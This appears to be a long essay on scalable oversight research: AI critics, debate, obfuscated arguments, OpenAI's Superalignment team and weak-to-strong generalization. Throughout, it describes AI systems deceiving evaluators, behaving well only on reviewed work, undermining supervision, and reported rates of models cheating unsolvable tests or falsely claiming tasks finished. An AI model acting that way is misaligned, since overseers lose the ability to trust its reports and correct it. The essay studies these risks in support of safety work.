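The 50% figure in OpenAI's plan came from *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), by Saunders, Yeh and colleagues. They collected more than 6,000 questions about over 2,000 short texts, each asking for a summary of one aspect of a text, and trained models to imitate human-written criticisms of the summaries. In one example, a summary said a story was set in a medieval kingdom, and the criticism pointed out that the setting was a video game, since the king was Steve from *Minecraft*.

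People who saw the model's criticisms reported about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. The researchers also had people write deliberately misleading summaries, and assisted readers found the intended flaw 50% more often. The second result is more relevant to the worry that models could fool their human evaluators, although the deception came from human writers and not from a model trained to please its raters.

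Most of the flaws that assisted readers reported came directly from the model. For every ten flaws that unaided readers found, assisted readers reported about fifteen, roughly ten from the model and five of their own. The model may have saved readers effort by naming flaws they would have found anyway, or the readers may have searched less carefully. Either could be acceptable to a company short of reviewers' time, but a less careful search would make readers more likely to miss flaws that the model doesn't mention.

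Saunders and colleagues found some evidence that AI assistance could keep pace with the growing difficulty of evaluation. Larger models wrote answers whose flaws were harder to identify, but on most tasks they were also better at criticizing their own answers. The researchers also compared how well a model could tell whether an answer was flawed with how well it could say what the flaw was. They found no clear sign that the second ability was catching up with the first as models grew, and concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they do not put into criticisms, where a human judge could use it.

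Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* proposed a general design for such experiments. Researchers choose tasks at which human specialists succeed but ordinary people and current models fail. They then let ordinary people use the model's help and check their answers against the specialists'. In a first trial, participants could chat with an unreliable model while answering exam questions from many academic subjects, or questions about long texts that they had limited time to read. The paper reports that they did substantially better than the model alone and than they did unaided. They apparently used some of the model's knowledge without adopting all of its errors.

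The most encouraging test of debate came in 2024. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues had debaters argue over two possible answers to questions about stories the judge could not read. Debaters could quote the story, and a tool showed the judge which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help, and a weaker language model acting as judge improved from 48% to 76%. Judges also became more accurate when the researchers selected debaters' arguments for persuasiveness.

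This seems to contradict Wen and colleagues' finding that training a model to win approval made people worse judges. One difference is that in a debate both sides become more persuasive, and the side with the truth has better material. But Khan and colleagues' set-up favoured the truth in ways that real work may not. The judge could trust the quotations, the evidence for the right answer was in the story, and one of the two answers was always right, whereas the engineer at the bank might face two debaters who are both wrong.

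*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, tested whether the benefit extended to other kinds of question. Weaker models judged stronger ones on reading, mathematics, coding, logic and images. On every task, debate beat "consultancy", in which a single model argues for an answer assigned to it at random. This is a fairly weak test, since the consultant argues for a wrong answer about half the time. Having the judge answer the question alone is a more demanding comparison. Debate beat that on reading tasks where the judge could not see the text, but the results were mixed when the judge and debaters had the same information.

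Debate clearly helped judges who lacked information, a problem the survey calls partial observability and classes as tractable. It did not reliably help judges who had all the information but lacked the skill to use it, which is closer to the problem OpenAI called fundamental. This difference is probably the most important finding for OpenAI's bet. The judges were language models, so people might do better. Stronger debaters made the judges somewhat more accurate, but the gain was smaller than in earlier studies.

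Later work has been less encouraging. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, from 2025, treats oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger AI system, and rates both on a scale like the one used in chess. When the AI system was rated 400 points higher, a gap that gives the stronger chess player odds of ten to one, the overseer won about half of the debates but only about a tenth of the games in which it had to detect a back door hidden in code. The games are small and artificial, so the percentages are weak evidence about real systems, but they suggest that success at debate does not guarantee success at other forms of oversight.

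Irving described a more basic problem when Tom Reed interviewed him on June 29, 2026 for 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization. Human debaters can argue for hours and exchange dozens or hundreds of points, but according to Irving, when models argue back and forth, their accuracy declines and the exchange breaks down after a few turns. He does not expect superintelligent models to have this weakness, so he thinks current experiments don't yet test the case that matters.

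### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

The best-known objection to debate came from people trying to make it work. At OpenAI, Irving hired Beth Barnes, who ran debates between people about physics problems in front of a judge who did not know the answers. She found ways for the dishonest side to win, changed the rules to block them and ran more debates, but one strategy still worked. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the dishonest debater would give a complicated argument that sounded right but was wrong, and neither debater would know where the mistake was. The honest debater could only say that there was probably a flaw somewhere, and the dishonest one could answer that an opponent who really knew of a flaw would be able to point to it.

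Researchers call this the problem of obfuscated arguments. Suppose debater A defends the bank's payment software with a 100-step argument that contains one false step, and the engineer has time to check only one step. B can win by naming the false step if B knows which one it is, but has only a 1% chance of picking it by guessing. The engineer cannot reject every argument that is too long to check, because correct arguments about complicated software are long too.

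Irving thinks any scalable oversight method, not only debate, is likely to face this problem once people can no longer supervise reliably. That includes amplification and constitutional AI, in which a model judges outputs against written principles. The models would be better than people but still limited, so they could be good at producing evidence for a false claim and bad at finding the evidence against it.

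In June 2025 Irving and his co-authors proposed a partial answer, called prover-estimator debate. One model, the prover, breaks its argument into steps. The other, the estimator, gives each step a probability of being true, but does not have to find the false step. The prover must then pick a step whose probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that step.

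In the bank example, the estimator could give each of the 100 steps a probability of 99%. If the steps are independent, the probability that they are all true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the argument does not show that the software is safe. A prover who does not know where the flaw is cannot easily show that any estimate is wrong. The estimator no longer needs to solve a harder problem than the prover did.

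This also causes some good arguments to fail. If every step had a 99.9% probability of being right, the whole argument would be 90% likely to be right. A difference of less than one percentage point per step, too small for a judge to notice, would decide whether the engineer should accept the change. The guarantee for prover-estimator debate therefore requires a "stable" argument, one whose conclusion does not depend on such small differences. An argument that gives several independent reasons for its conclusion can be stable, but a long chain in which every step has to hold usually is not. The prover must also know how to defend the true claims in its argument. Nobody has shown that most of the arguments a superhuman system would need to make meet both conditions.

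A year after the proposal, Irving said in the interview that the problem still had no good solution, and that nobody could yet prove, even in a toy mathematical setting, that scalable oversight would work. In 2025 he and others at the UK's AI Security Institute set out what a case for debate would require: good human input, guarantees that training explores enough possible behaviour, and a solution to obfuscated arguments (Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues, 2025, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*). Together these would establish only that training rewards the right behaviour, which is one part of alignment.

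### Who checks the assistant

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, raised a different objection in *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research*. He said the approach has a chicken-and-egg problem. Developers argue that a system is safe because a safe assistant helped them evaluate it, but they have not yet shown how to build the first safe assistant.

Recursive reward modeling does have a candidate for the first case, because people judge the first assistant without AI help, for example by reading a chapter and checking its summary. But this shows only that the first assistant does well on the tasks people checked, not that its help stays reliable on harder tasks or when training rewards the next system for exploiting its mistakes.

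The circularity is more serious for some kinds of help than for others. If a critic points to a line of code and explains how a payment could go through twice, the engineer can check the line without trusting the critic. A false alarm wastes some time. But a reader has to rely on a chapter summary, because it replaces the evidence. The engineer still has to trust the critic to some extent, because they can check only the flaws it reports. Saunders and colleagues trained the same model to write answers and to criticize them, so that the critic could use any information the model had about mistakes in its answers. For the same reason, the critic would probably miss mistakes that the model couldn't recognize when writing.

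Krueger suggests limiting reliance on the assistant by having developers judge a system both with and without AI help and deploy it only if both judgements find it safe. For tasks that people feel able to judge, the assistant could then add objections but not remove any. He would rather not build systems for tasks beyond that, such as running a company as chief executive. A commenter replied that the danger comes mainly from training models that capable, whatever job people then give them. If such models exist anyway, the commenter added, people will probably want well-aligned AI systems that can help with complex tasks.

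Another reply is that safety researchers should perhaps leave this work to companies, which have strong commercial reasons to train models to superhuman performance and will pursue research on superhuman feedback without encouragement once it becomes tractable. This seems right for code review and other work that customers pay for, but it is less convincing for a method whose main benefit is catching a system that deceives its evaluators well enough to satisfy customers.

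### Hard tasks without clear answers

Leike, who helped make the bet and has since moved to Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026 that his team had spent a good part of 2025 on scalable oversight of hard, "fuzzy" tasks and had not made much progress. Fuzzy tasks have no clear test of success, such as judging whether a research idea is worth pursuing. The team did not know why it had not made more progress, but its best guess was that the fuzzy tasks for which it had reliable labels did not benefit from extra reasoning, which left its techniques nothing to improve.

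If that guess is right, the tests may be as much at fault as the methods. The tests need known right answers, which the Anthropic design gets from specialists. This works for exam questions and facts in a story, but it works badly where specialists disagree and cannot work where no person knows the answer. The tasks that are easiest to use in experiments are therefore the least like those that motivated OpenAI's plan.

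Each experiment also had to put the judge at an artificial disadvantage. Readers in the Anthropic trial had too little time, Khan and colleagues hid the story from the judges, and Kenton and colleagues used a weaker model as judge. These were reasonable stand-ins, and researchers could hardly have done otherwise without superhuman systems. But a method that helps a judge who lacks time or the text might do little for one who cannot follow the argument.

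Leike does not think the lack of progress is fatal. He argues that aligning a superintelligence directly may be extremely difficult, but researchers only need to build an AI system that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. They could read and understand its work because alignment research is their own field. Where fuzzy judgement remains a bottleneck, they could collect examples of good research taste, let models try many things and filter the results, or ask models to replicate the most interesting findings several times.

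A comment on the post points out that human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes. But if one model, or a few closely related ones, does most of the research, the same errors of judgement may appear everywhere, and replicating the work with the same model would repeat them. A person could not catch all these errors by checking a few decisions, because even writing research code involves dozens of small choices about what to plot and which patterns deserve attention.

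Leike also wrote that alignment was still "on easy mode" because people could read and understand what models produced. More than three years after the plan he co-wrote called the limit fundamental, he still thought it had not been reached.

### Whether the bet needed a fundamental limit

In August 2026 Irving debated the subject for 90 minutes with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, at the ILIAD III conference. They began by taking turns stating beliefs and raising or lowering a hand to show how much they disagreed. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky first claimed that current human institutions, or anything close to them, could not align superhuman systems. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

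However, Irving is not optimistic about current methods. Two months earlier, he had told 80,000 Hours that the right time to slow AI development was now or already past. He had also just co-founded Resolution, a nonprofit that treats scalable oversight as only one of several bets, all of which could fail. In its founding statement, Resolution warns that debate is useless if its safe outcomes exist in theory but practical training cannot reach them. This suggests that Irving and Yudkowsky disagree less about whether current methods are adequate than about whether research could produce adequate ones.

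If Yudkowsky is right, the limit is real, but funding AI-assisted evaluation is a poor response to it because no achievable amount of assistance would be enough. A fundamental limit supports OpenAI's bet only if assistance can extend human judgement well past the point where it would otherwise fail.

The third pillar of OpenAI's plan sharpens this tension. OpenAI believed that evaluating alignment research is much easier than producing it, especially with AI help, and wanted people to spend more and more of their time reviewing research by AI systems. That only works if people, with help, can still tell good research from bad. The plan therefore assumed that human judgement would be inadequate for some tasks but reliable for evaluating alignment research, on which everything else depended. Both could be true, particularly if the AI systems are only about as capable as human researchers, but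 Leike counts alignment research among the fuzzy tasks, and the difficulty with those tasks is a reason for doubt.

Most of the work OpenAI had funded by August 2022 would have been useful even if human feedback had no fundamental limit, since chapter summaries, quotations and criticisms all help reviewers who are only short of time. OpenAI's later work on critics did not involve superhuman outputs either. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues report that models trained to criticize code also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless. The critics sometimes invented problems, but people working with a critic did so less often than the critic alone, while catching a similar number of real bugs.

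Debate is harder to justify without the stronger claim. It requires two capable models and a judge, and when the judge already has all the relevant information, asking the judge directly may work as well. Debate's distinctive purpose is to let people supervise systems whose work they could not otherwise judge. For reviewers who only lack time, a good critic would probably provide much of the benefit with fewer resources. Research on obfuscated arguments likewise matters most when nobody can find the flaw.

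That does not make the more speculative research a mistake, because when OpenAI published its plan, nobody knew how soon models would produce work their evaluators could not judge, and the simpler tools offered a way to learn about that harder problem with little extra effort. Irving says that AI companies are still counting on some version of scalable oversight, combined with training models to have good character and monitoring them closely. He also believes that these companies have been training reasoning models against the models' own criticisms since OpenAI's o1, and that this works on fuzzier tasks up to a point. He has not worked at an AI company during that time.

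Christiano, who helped devise both debate and amplification, is also optimistic about the approach mainly in the near term. In a November 2026 interview, summarized in Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he expected better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models, but he did not give any single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. On that view, AI-assisted evaluation would be worth funding even if RLHF's limit turned out to be practical rather than fundamental, but its value for superhuman systems is still largely unproven.

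## The Superalignment team and where people and money went

In July 2023, less than a year after publishing that plan, OpenAI built a team around the plan's argument about human judgement. It gave Leike and Ilya Sutskever, its co-founder and chief scientist, four years to work out how to make AI systems follow human intent even when the systems are much smarter than people (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023). OpenAI called such systems superintelligence and thought they could arrive within the decade. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

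### Four steps and a footnote

OpenAI made its case for the team in four steps:

1. Current alignment techniques, such as RLHF, rely on people's ability to supervise AI.
2. People will not be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than themselves.
3. Current techniques will therefore not scale to superintelligence.
4. Aligning superintelligence therefore requires scientific and technical breakthroughs.

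Step 1 is true of RLHF, but it doesn't specify whether the supervisors may have AI help. The survey's labels have the same ambiguity. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike told the podcast host Daniel Filan that scalable oversight was "a natural continuation" of RLHF. OpenAI's plan relied on giving people such help, so the argument makes sense only if step 2 is about people judging without it.

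Leike gave several reasons for step 2. He told Filan that AI systems doing alignment research might amount to millions of virtual people, so nobody could review all of their work, and reviewers would miss important bugs in the work they did see. He also told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that raters want a model to learn not to write bugs, but their ratings could equally teach it "Don't write bugs that humans find." He still thought, as he had in 2022, that people could mostly tell better answers from worse ones, because ChatGPT's tasks were not that complex.

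Step 3 needs a further assumption. Raters see only a small sample of what a model does, and developers rely on the model to generalize, or apply what it learned to new cases, for the rest. If a model learned honesty from questions that people can check and stayed honest on the rest, RLHF could keep working even after raters could no longer judge all of its answers. Leike gave examples of generalization succeeding and failing. InstructGPT, which learned to follow instructions from almost entirely English data, also followed them in German, though it sometimes answered in English. ChatGPT learned to refuse to help with crimes, but users could get around this by asking it to play a role. He did not think anyone knew why the first behavior had generalized and the second had not. OpenAI had recently set up a group to study the question, which became the subject of the Superalignment team's first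 paper.

In a footnote to step 2, OpenAI named two other assumptions that could fail: that models generalize well once they are in use, and that they cannot detect and undermine supervision during training. If either failed, alignment could fail even with a supervisor whose judgement was perfect. For example, the bank's engineer might be able to find every flaw in the agent's code, but the agent might be able to tell which changes the engineer would review and behave well only on those. Every rating would be correct, but training would not correct the agent's behaviour on the other changes. Conversely, if models generalized favourably, alignment could succeed even if people lost the ability to judge their work.

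The research programme was therefore broader than the argument for it. Leike divided it into training and validation. For training, OpenAI wanted to use AI systems to help people evaluate models, and to control how models generalize from tasks that people can supervise. For validation, it planned to automate searches for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in a model's internal computation, and to train misaligned models on purpose to see whether its tests caught them. Leike wanted to keep the validation tests out of training. If developers train a model until the signs of deception inside it disappear, they may only have made the test useless.

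Some of these tools barely worked yet. OpenAI had used GPT-4 to write explanations of about 300,000 neurons (the small computing units of a neural network) in the older model GPT-2, but Leike said the explanations were on average not very good. He considered interpretability neither necessary nor sufficient for solving alignment, but he thought it would be crazy not to try it, because researchers can measure and alter every part of a neural network exactly.

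### A smaller target

Leike expected a real solution for superintelligence to look quite different from existing methods, and he hoped it might include mathematical guarantees. It would need the breakthroughs of step 4, but he did not expect people to make all of them unaided. OpenAI's immediate goal was "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". The team would align this AI system, which would then help align a somewhat more capable successor, and so on up to superintelligence. Leike told Wiblin that aligning a vastly smarter system was "not the problem that we fundamentally need to solve", and that it might be beyond anyone alive today. He assumed that others would make models capable enough to do research, leaving his team to make them trustworthy.

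Although the premise was therefore about superintelligence, the project dealt with systems whose work people might still be able to judge. Like the 2022 plan, the project depended on people being able to do so, and Leike again argued that evaluating work is easier than producing it. He said that choosing a good smartphone is easier than building one, and that reviewing a paper takes much less effort than doing the research.

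He still did not think ordinary RLHF would be enough for the automated researcher, partly because such a researcher would produce so much work. He wanted AI to take over 99% or 99.9% of the tasks in alignment research, which he thought would multiply output by a hundred or a thousand. If a project takes 1,000 hours and a careful review takes ten, people who stopped doing research and only reviewed it could keep up with a hundredfold increase. A thousandfold increase would leave them one hour per project, too little for a careful review even if they could evaluate any single project well.

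Leike put the chance that some version of the plan would align superintelligence at 85%, up from about 60% a year earlier. One of his reasons was that RLHF had worked much better than he expected when he began working on it, when he thought it might not succeed in a reasonable time. His doubts about RLHF came from a forecast about future systems. He also cited language models' knowledge of what people value, the possibility of measuring progress, and the modest target. Traders on a play-money prediction market put the team's chance of succeeding within its four years at 15%, which Leike pointed out was a harder test than the one he had estimated.

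Some critics doubted that the smaller target was much easier. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, argued that a human-level alignment researcher would be a general AI, equally able to make AI more capable, and that OpenAI would have to align it without its help. Filan asked what problems would be left once OpenAI had aligned a system that was creative, could plan and understood misalignment well. Leike replied that the system could be useful without pursuing long-term goals. People could give it small tasks, such as suggesting the next experiment for a paper, and combine the results. It could also be inefficient, because it would not have to compete with other companies' products. Filan objected that choosing the next experiment requires a view of the whole project. Leike thought describing the wider goal in the model's instructions would be enough.

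The same blogger worried that errors would build up from one generation to the next, as in a game of telephone. If each generation had a 95% chance of aligning its successor, the chance of ten successes in a row would be about 60%. People would check the work at each step, but thezvi doubted that their checks would be good where it mattered. Evaluating research could be easier than producing it in nearly all cases, yet harder for the few results that a deceptive system would use to mislead its reviewers. Academic review, one of Leike's examples, is not very reassuring either. Leike had written that reviewers agree 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper. In the other 23% of cases, one of the two reviewers must be wrong, so at least 11.5% of all verdicts are wrong.

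Christiano took a position between the two in the same discussion. He thought debate and amplification were unlikely to scale indefinitely without major conceptual progress, but he found it very plausible that people could get huge amounts of research out of AI systems before the risk of a takeover became significant. Leike's plan needs such a period, when AI systems can do alignment research but can't yet defeat their overseers.

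### Errors that nobody notices

The most serious criticism of the plan came three years later from Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, including Irving, at the UK's AI Security Institute. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), they argue that a company could deploy a dangerous system in the sincere belief that it was safe, even if no AI system deceived anyone or sabotaged the research. They also set aside the case where nobody finds a solution and everybody knows it.

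Researchers ultimately have to estimate how likely the next system is to be secretly pursuing its own goals. Nobody can measure this directly, because giving the system a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe is not an acceptable test. Researchers instead have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, judge how much the results reveal about real situations, and combine many results into one estimate.

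Bowkis and colleagues think people are systematically bad at such tasks without noticing. For example, physicists in the 19th century widely believed, without good evidence, that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiments eventually corrected them. Alignment researchers may not get that chance, because they could discover their mistake only by deploying a misaligned system.

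Combined test results can be much weaker evidence than they appear, because the tests may share a false assumption. Suppose a company runs ten tests, each of which misses a deceptive model 30% of the time. If the tests are independent, the chance that such a model passes all ten is about six in a million. But suppose there is also a 5% chance that all ten miss the deception because they wrongly assume, for example, that the model cannot recognize a test. The chance of passing all ten is then at least 5%, and a hundred more tests of the same kind would not bring it below 5%. A reviewer who checked each test separately could find nothing wrong with how the company ran it and still accept an estimate that is too low by a factor of thousands.

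Human researchers make these mistakes too. Bowkis and colleagues expect the errors of AI systems doing research to be harder to catch, mainly because training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the rest. AI systems may also make mistakes that no reviewer would think to look for. For example, one might name a file "scheming_test.py" and reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

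So far the evidence for this is indirect. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on coding tasks with no possible solution, and OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished such tasks in 29% of samples. Researchers could easily catch these errors because they knew no solution existed. But the argument concerns questions to which nobody knows the answer, where error rates are very hard to measure.

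Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025) suggests reducing the problem by first automating empirical research, whose results are easier to check, and using it to test and improve methods of evaluating everything else. Bowkis and colleagues point out, however, that even apparently clear-cut work contains judgement calls. A system that automatically tests models for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviour to look for and how to interpret what it finds, and those decisions affect the overall estimate. Bowkis and colleagues see two main candidate remedies, scalable oversight and better generalization, the same two that OpenAI had chosen for training in 2023.

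If Bowkis and colleagues are right, human judgement becomes a problem well before superintelligence. OpenAI's premise would then apply to the project it funded. But the project would also be much less likely to work, because people could not rely on their own review of the automated researcher's results.

### The compute pledge and the end of the team

OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Leike told Wiblin that the total included everything the company had access to or had ordered, and that the 20% was for the problem as a whole, not necessarily for his team. He called it the largest single investment in alignment so far, and plausibly larger than all others combined. The team's strategy was to make progress on alignment by using large amounts of compute to run AI critics, automated interpretability and eventually the automated researcher.

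Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge in full, the pledged amount would have become a smaller share of the company's computing power as the total grew. If the total had doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would have been 10% of it after one year and 2.5% after three. Leike preferred to compare the pledge with OpenAI's earlier spending on alignment, and said the increase was much more than threefold.

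Six people familiar with the Superalignment team's work told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that the team never received anything close to that share and that OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down its requests for extra capacity. One of them said nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the total in the fourth year. Under the last reading, OpenAI could have kept its promise while giving the team very little in the first year. Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not comment, but Leike also said publicly that his team had at times been "struggling for compute".

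Company politics probably made the shortage worse. In November 2023 Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, voted to fire its chief executive, Sam Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever never came back to work. Kahn's sources said the team had lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments about computing power. Five said the problems got worse after this, while another said they had existed from the start.

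In December 2023 OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, also announced $10 million in grants for outside research on aligning superhuman systems. Academic laboratories, nonprofits and individuals could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million. The topics included scalable oversight, interpretability and weak-to-strong generalization, so the programme extended the team's priorities to researchers elsewhere.

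In May 2024 Sutskever left OpenAI, and Leike resigned within days, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 people, ten months into its planned four years, and moved its members to other groups. John Schulman, who had written the 2022 plan with Leike, took over scientific leadership of alignment work but left for Anthropic that August.

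Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered Leike by describing a different approach, one that emphasized rigorous testing and "a very tight feedback loop" and focused much more on models in development than on theories about how to make future ones safe. The 2026 figure on how often GPT-5.5 lies about unfinished work is the kind of measurement this approach produces. Researchers can learn a great deal about current models from such measurements, but the Superalignment team had existed to prepare for problems that current models did not yet have.

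None of this refuted OpenAI's argument about human judgement, and the company did not withdraw it. The argument was a reason to solve the problem before superintelligence arrived, but it did not settle how many chips that work should get in a given quarter, when other teams wanted them for products.

### What researchers worked on

At OpenAI, work on current models, including improving RLHF, came to involve more people than work on future problems. One would expect people to have moved the other way, from improving RLHF to replacing or extending it, if the belief that RLHF cannot scale had determined the field's priorities. Leike told Filan that the old alignment team had two parts, one for current models and one for future problems. The part for future problems became Superalignment, with about 20 people. The work on current models spread to other teams after the success of ChatGPT and came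 to involve probably more than a hundred people, perhaps hundreds.

The same seems to be true of the industry as a whole. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, an annual survey by the consultancy Arb Research, estimates that more than 500 full-time staff at AI companies work on what it calls iterative alignment, or improving models by optimizing their outputs. Most of this is ordinary post-training. The estimate is rough, but it is far more people than the Superalignment team ever had.

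In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 safety papers by research area. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published the papers between January 2022 and July 2024. Four areas accounted for 69 of them. The study also considered what companies stood to gain from each kind of research.

| Area | Papers | What companies gain, according to Delaney and colleagues |
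|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | More helpful models and fewer embarrassing answers |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | Easier hiring, help with rules on explainability, indirect improvements to models |
| Robustness | 10 | Models that customers can use where mistakes are costly |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Evidence for regulators and the public |

The other 11 papers covered power-seeking, honesty, safety by design, unlearning (removing dangerous abilities from a model) and deliberately misaligned test models. No papers covered interactions between AI systems or controlling AI systems that their developers do not trust.

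The 31 papers on human feedback include work on RLHF itself and AI feedback as well as debate and amplification, so their number doesn't measure how much work went into extending human judgement or how much effect OpenAI's argument had. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to favour the methods in this category that are closest to practical use, because they bring benefits sooner and more reliably. The study treats its two and a half years as a single period, so it cannot show whether priorities changed after July 2023.

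The 2025 review lists six outputs on debate that year and four on weak-to-strong generalization, compared with 44 on sparse coding, an interpretability method that breaks a model's internal activity into recognizable concepts. Its entries add up to roughly 200 outputs on interpretability and 25 on the group of approaches that includes debate and weak-to-strong generalization. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, and a commenter reported that the titles in one section appeared to be invented. Such errors could change individual counts, but they are unlikely to explain a ratio of eight to one.

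Published work probably understates what companies do on scalable oversight. Leike told Wiblin that his team was not trying to write many papers. In a discussion quoted by thezvi, Wei Dai said that interest in debate and amplification seemed to have declined outside OpenAI over the previous three years. Christiano replied that many people were still working on methods that break tasks into parts, and that these methods were core to the default approach at all the laboratories. Both could be right if the work had moved into companies and become harder to see from outside.

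A broader count suggests that companies did concentrate on alignment, in a sense that includes the ordinary post-training OpenAI said would not scale. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, identified 1,178 safety and reliability papers among 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six universities. They found that the companies increasingly focused on alignment and on testing models before release, and paid less attention to problems that arise in use, such as bias.

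The clearest sign of the team's influence is that researchers still pursue its goal of automating alignment research. In 2026 Anthropic published experiments with automated alignment researchers and cited Leike and Sutskever's announcement for the idea that laboratories might automate this work. Bowkis and colleagues criticize a programme of this kind, which they model partly on Leike's 2022 plan.

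The argument about judgement may also have influenced some public funding. In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute, where Bowkis and colleagues work, launched the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million for outside research. The fund supports many kinds of alignment research, so its size does not measure how much governments spend on problems of human judgement.

### Commerce, habit and convenience

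Commercial value explains the largest group of researchers better than any view about superintelligence does. Leike told Filan that the success of RLHF had made models more valuable, which made companies more willing to invest in this kind of research. A laboratory that wanted to improve RLHF this year would hire the same people whether or not it expected the method to fail later.

Commercial demand explains interpretability research less well, since most customers do not see the results. Delaney and colleagues suggest that the number of papers may reflect Anthropic's particular values and history. They attribute 12 of the papers in this category to Anthropic, although their text gives the total as 17 instead of 19. Convenience probably matters too. Researchers can do useful interpretability work on small models, which universities can afford, and the results are easy to publish. Leike argued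 for interpretability partly on the grounds that researchers can measure and change a neural network precisely, an advantage that would exist even if people could judge every output perfectly.

Christiano thought it made sense for researchers outside the laboratories to put less emphasis on methods that break up tasks, such as debate, because these methods benefit a lot from large models. He regretted having tried them too early, on GPT-3. He also doubted that obfuscated arguments had much influence on what most people worked on. If he was right, the small number of papers on debate reflects who has access to capable models more than whether researchers think human judgement has a fundamental limit.

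Personal history also shaped the Superalignment team. Leike had worked on RLHF and recursive reward modeling for four years at DeepMind before he joined OpenAI, and brought that agenda with him. He originally planned to avoid relying on generalization to unfamiliar tasks, because researchers understood it poorly and it often failed. He changed his mind after asking what would be possible if they did understand it, a question Sutskever had also been raising. They did not need new evidence about human raters to make generalization one of the team's main subjects.

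The growth of research on AI control is harder to attribute to any of these causes. Control means getting useful work from AI systems while assuming they may be trying to subvert their overseers. Delaney and colleagues found no company papers on it up to July 2024, while the *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* lists 22 outputs from the whole field in 2025. These counts cover different groups of researchers, so they don't measure a trend. But the premise of control research is close to a possibility OpenAI had mentioned only in its footnote, that models might learn to detect and undermine supervision.

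## Weak-to-strong generalization as a test of the premise

In arguing for the Superalignment team, OpenAI assumed that training would stop working well once people could no longer judge a model's answers. Its earlier work on AI-assisted evaluation relied on much the same assumption. In the team's first paper, published in December 2023, researchers tried to test that assumption by measuring how much performance a capable model loses when a less capable supervisor trains it.

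OpenAI used the name "weak-to-strong generalization" for the effect it hoped for, in which a strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels does better than the supervisor. If the strong model loses little of its extra ability in this training, people could train it well even on tasks they judge badly, and RLHF might keep working for longer than its critics expect. If it loses most of that ability, the limits of human judgement also limit what training can achieve.

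### How the experiment works

Nobody had a superhuman model to experiment on, so Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman system. For each task they took three steps:

1. They trained the small model on correct labels and had it label a fresh set of examples, some of them wrongly.
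2. They trained the large model, the "student", on the small model's labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score is the "ceiling", an estimate of what the large model can do with perfect supervision.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) compares the three scores:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has closed 10 points of the 20-point gap between supervisor and ceiling, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. A student that matched the ceiling would score 1. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment with other models, points out that a student that copied its supervisor perfectly, mistakes included, would score 0.

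A PGR of 0.5 can occur at very different levels of accuracy. A supervisor at 98%, a student at 98.5% and a ceiling of 99% would give the same result as the example above. The measure is also unstable when the supervisor and the ceiling are close. If they are five points apart, a one-point error in the student's score changes the PGR by 0.2.

A student can do better than the labels it learns from, partly because errors can cancel out. Suppose a supervisor sees 100 similar true statements and labels 60 of them true and 40 false, with no pattern to the mistakes. A student that learns only the general tendency will label all 100 true. But if the 40 mistakes were all on long statements, the student could learn that long statements are false and repeat every mistake. Burns and colleagues tested this with artificial labels. Students did much better than the labels when the errors were random, but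 barely improved on them when the errors were easy for the student to predict.

The other reason is that a large model has already learned a lot from general text, so the labels may only need to show it which task to do, not how to do it.

### What OpenAI found in 2023

The models were versions of GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest system at the time, trained with different amounts of computing power. The largest used about ten million times as much as the smallest. A "GPT-2-level" supervisor was one of the smaller versions, not GPT-2 itself.

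| Task | PGR with direct training on weak labels | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment or ethics | Above 0.2, and often above 0.5 for the largest students | A "confidence loss", which raised the median from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 at the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 0.4 for some small gaps | Training through models of intermediate size |
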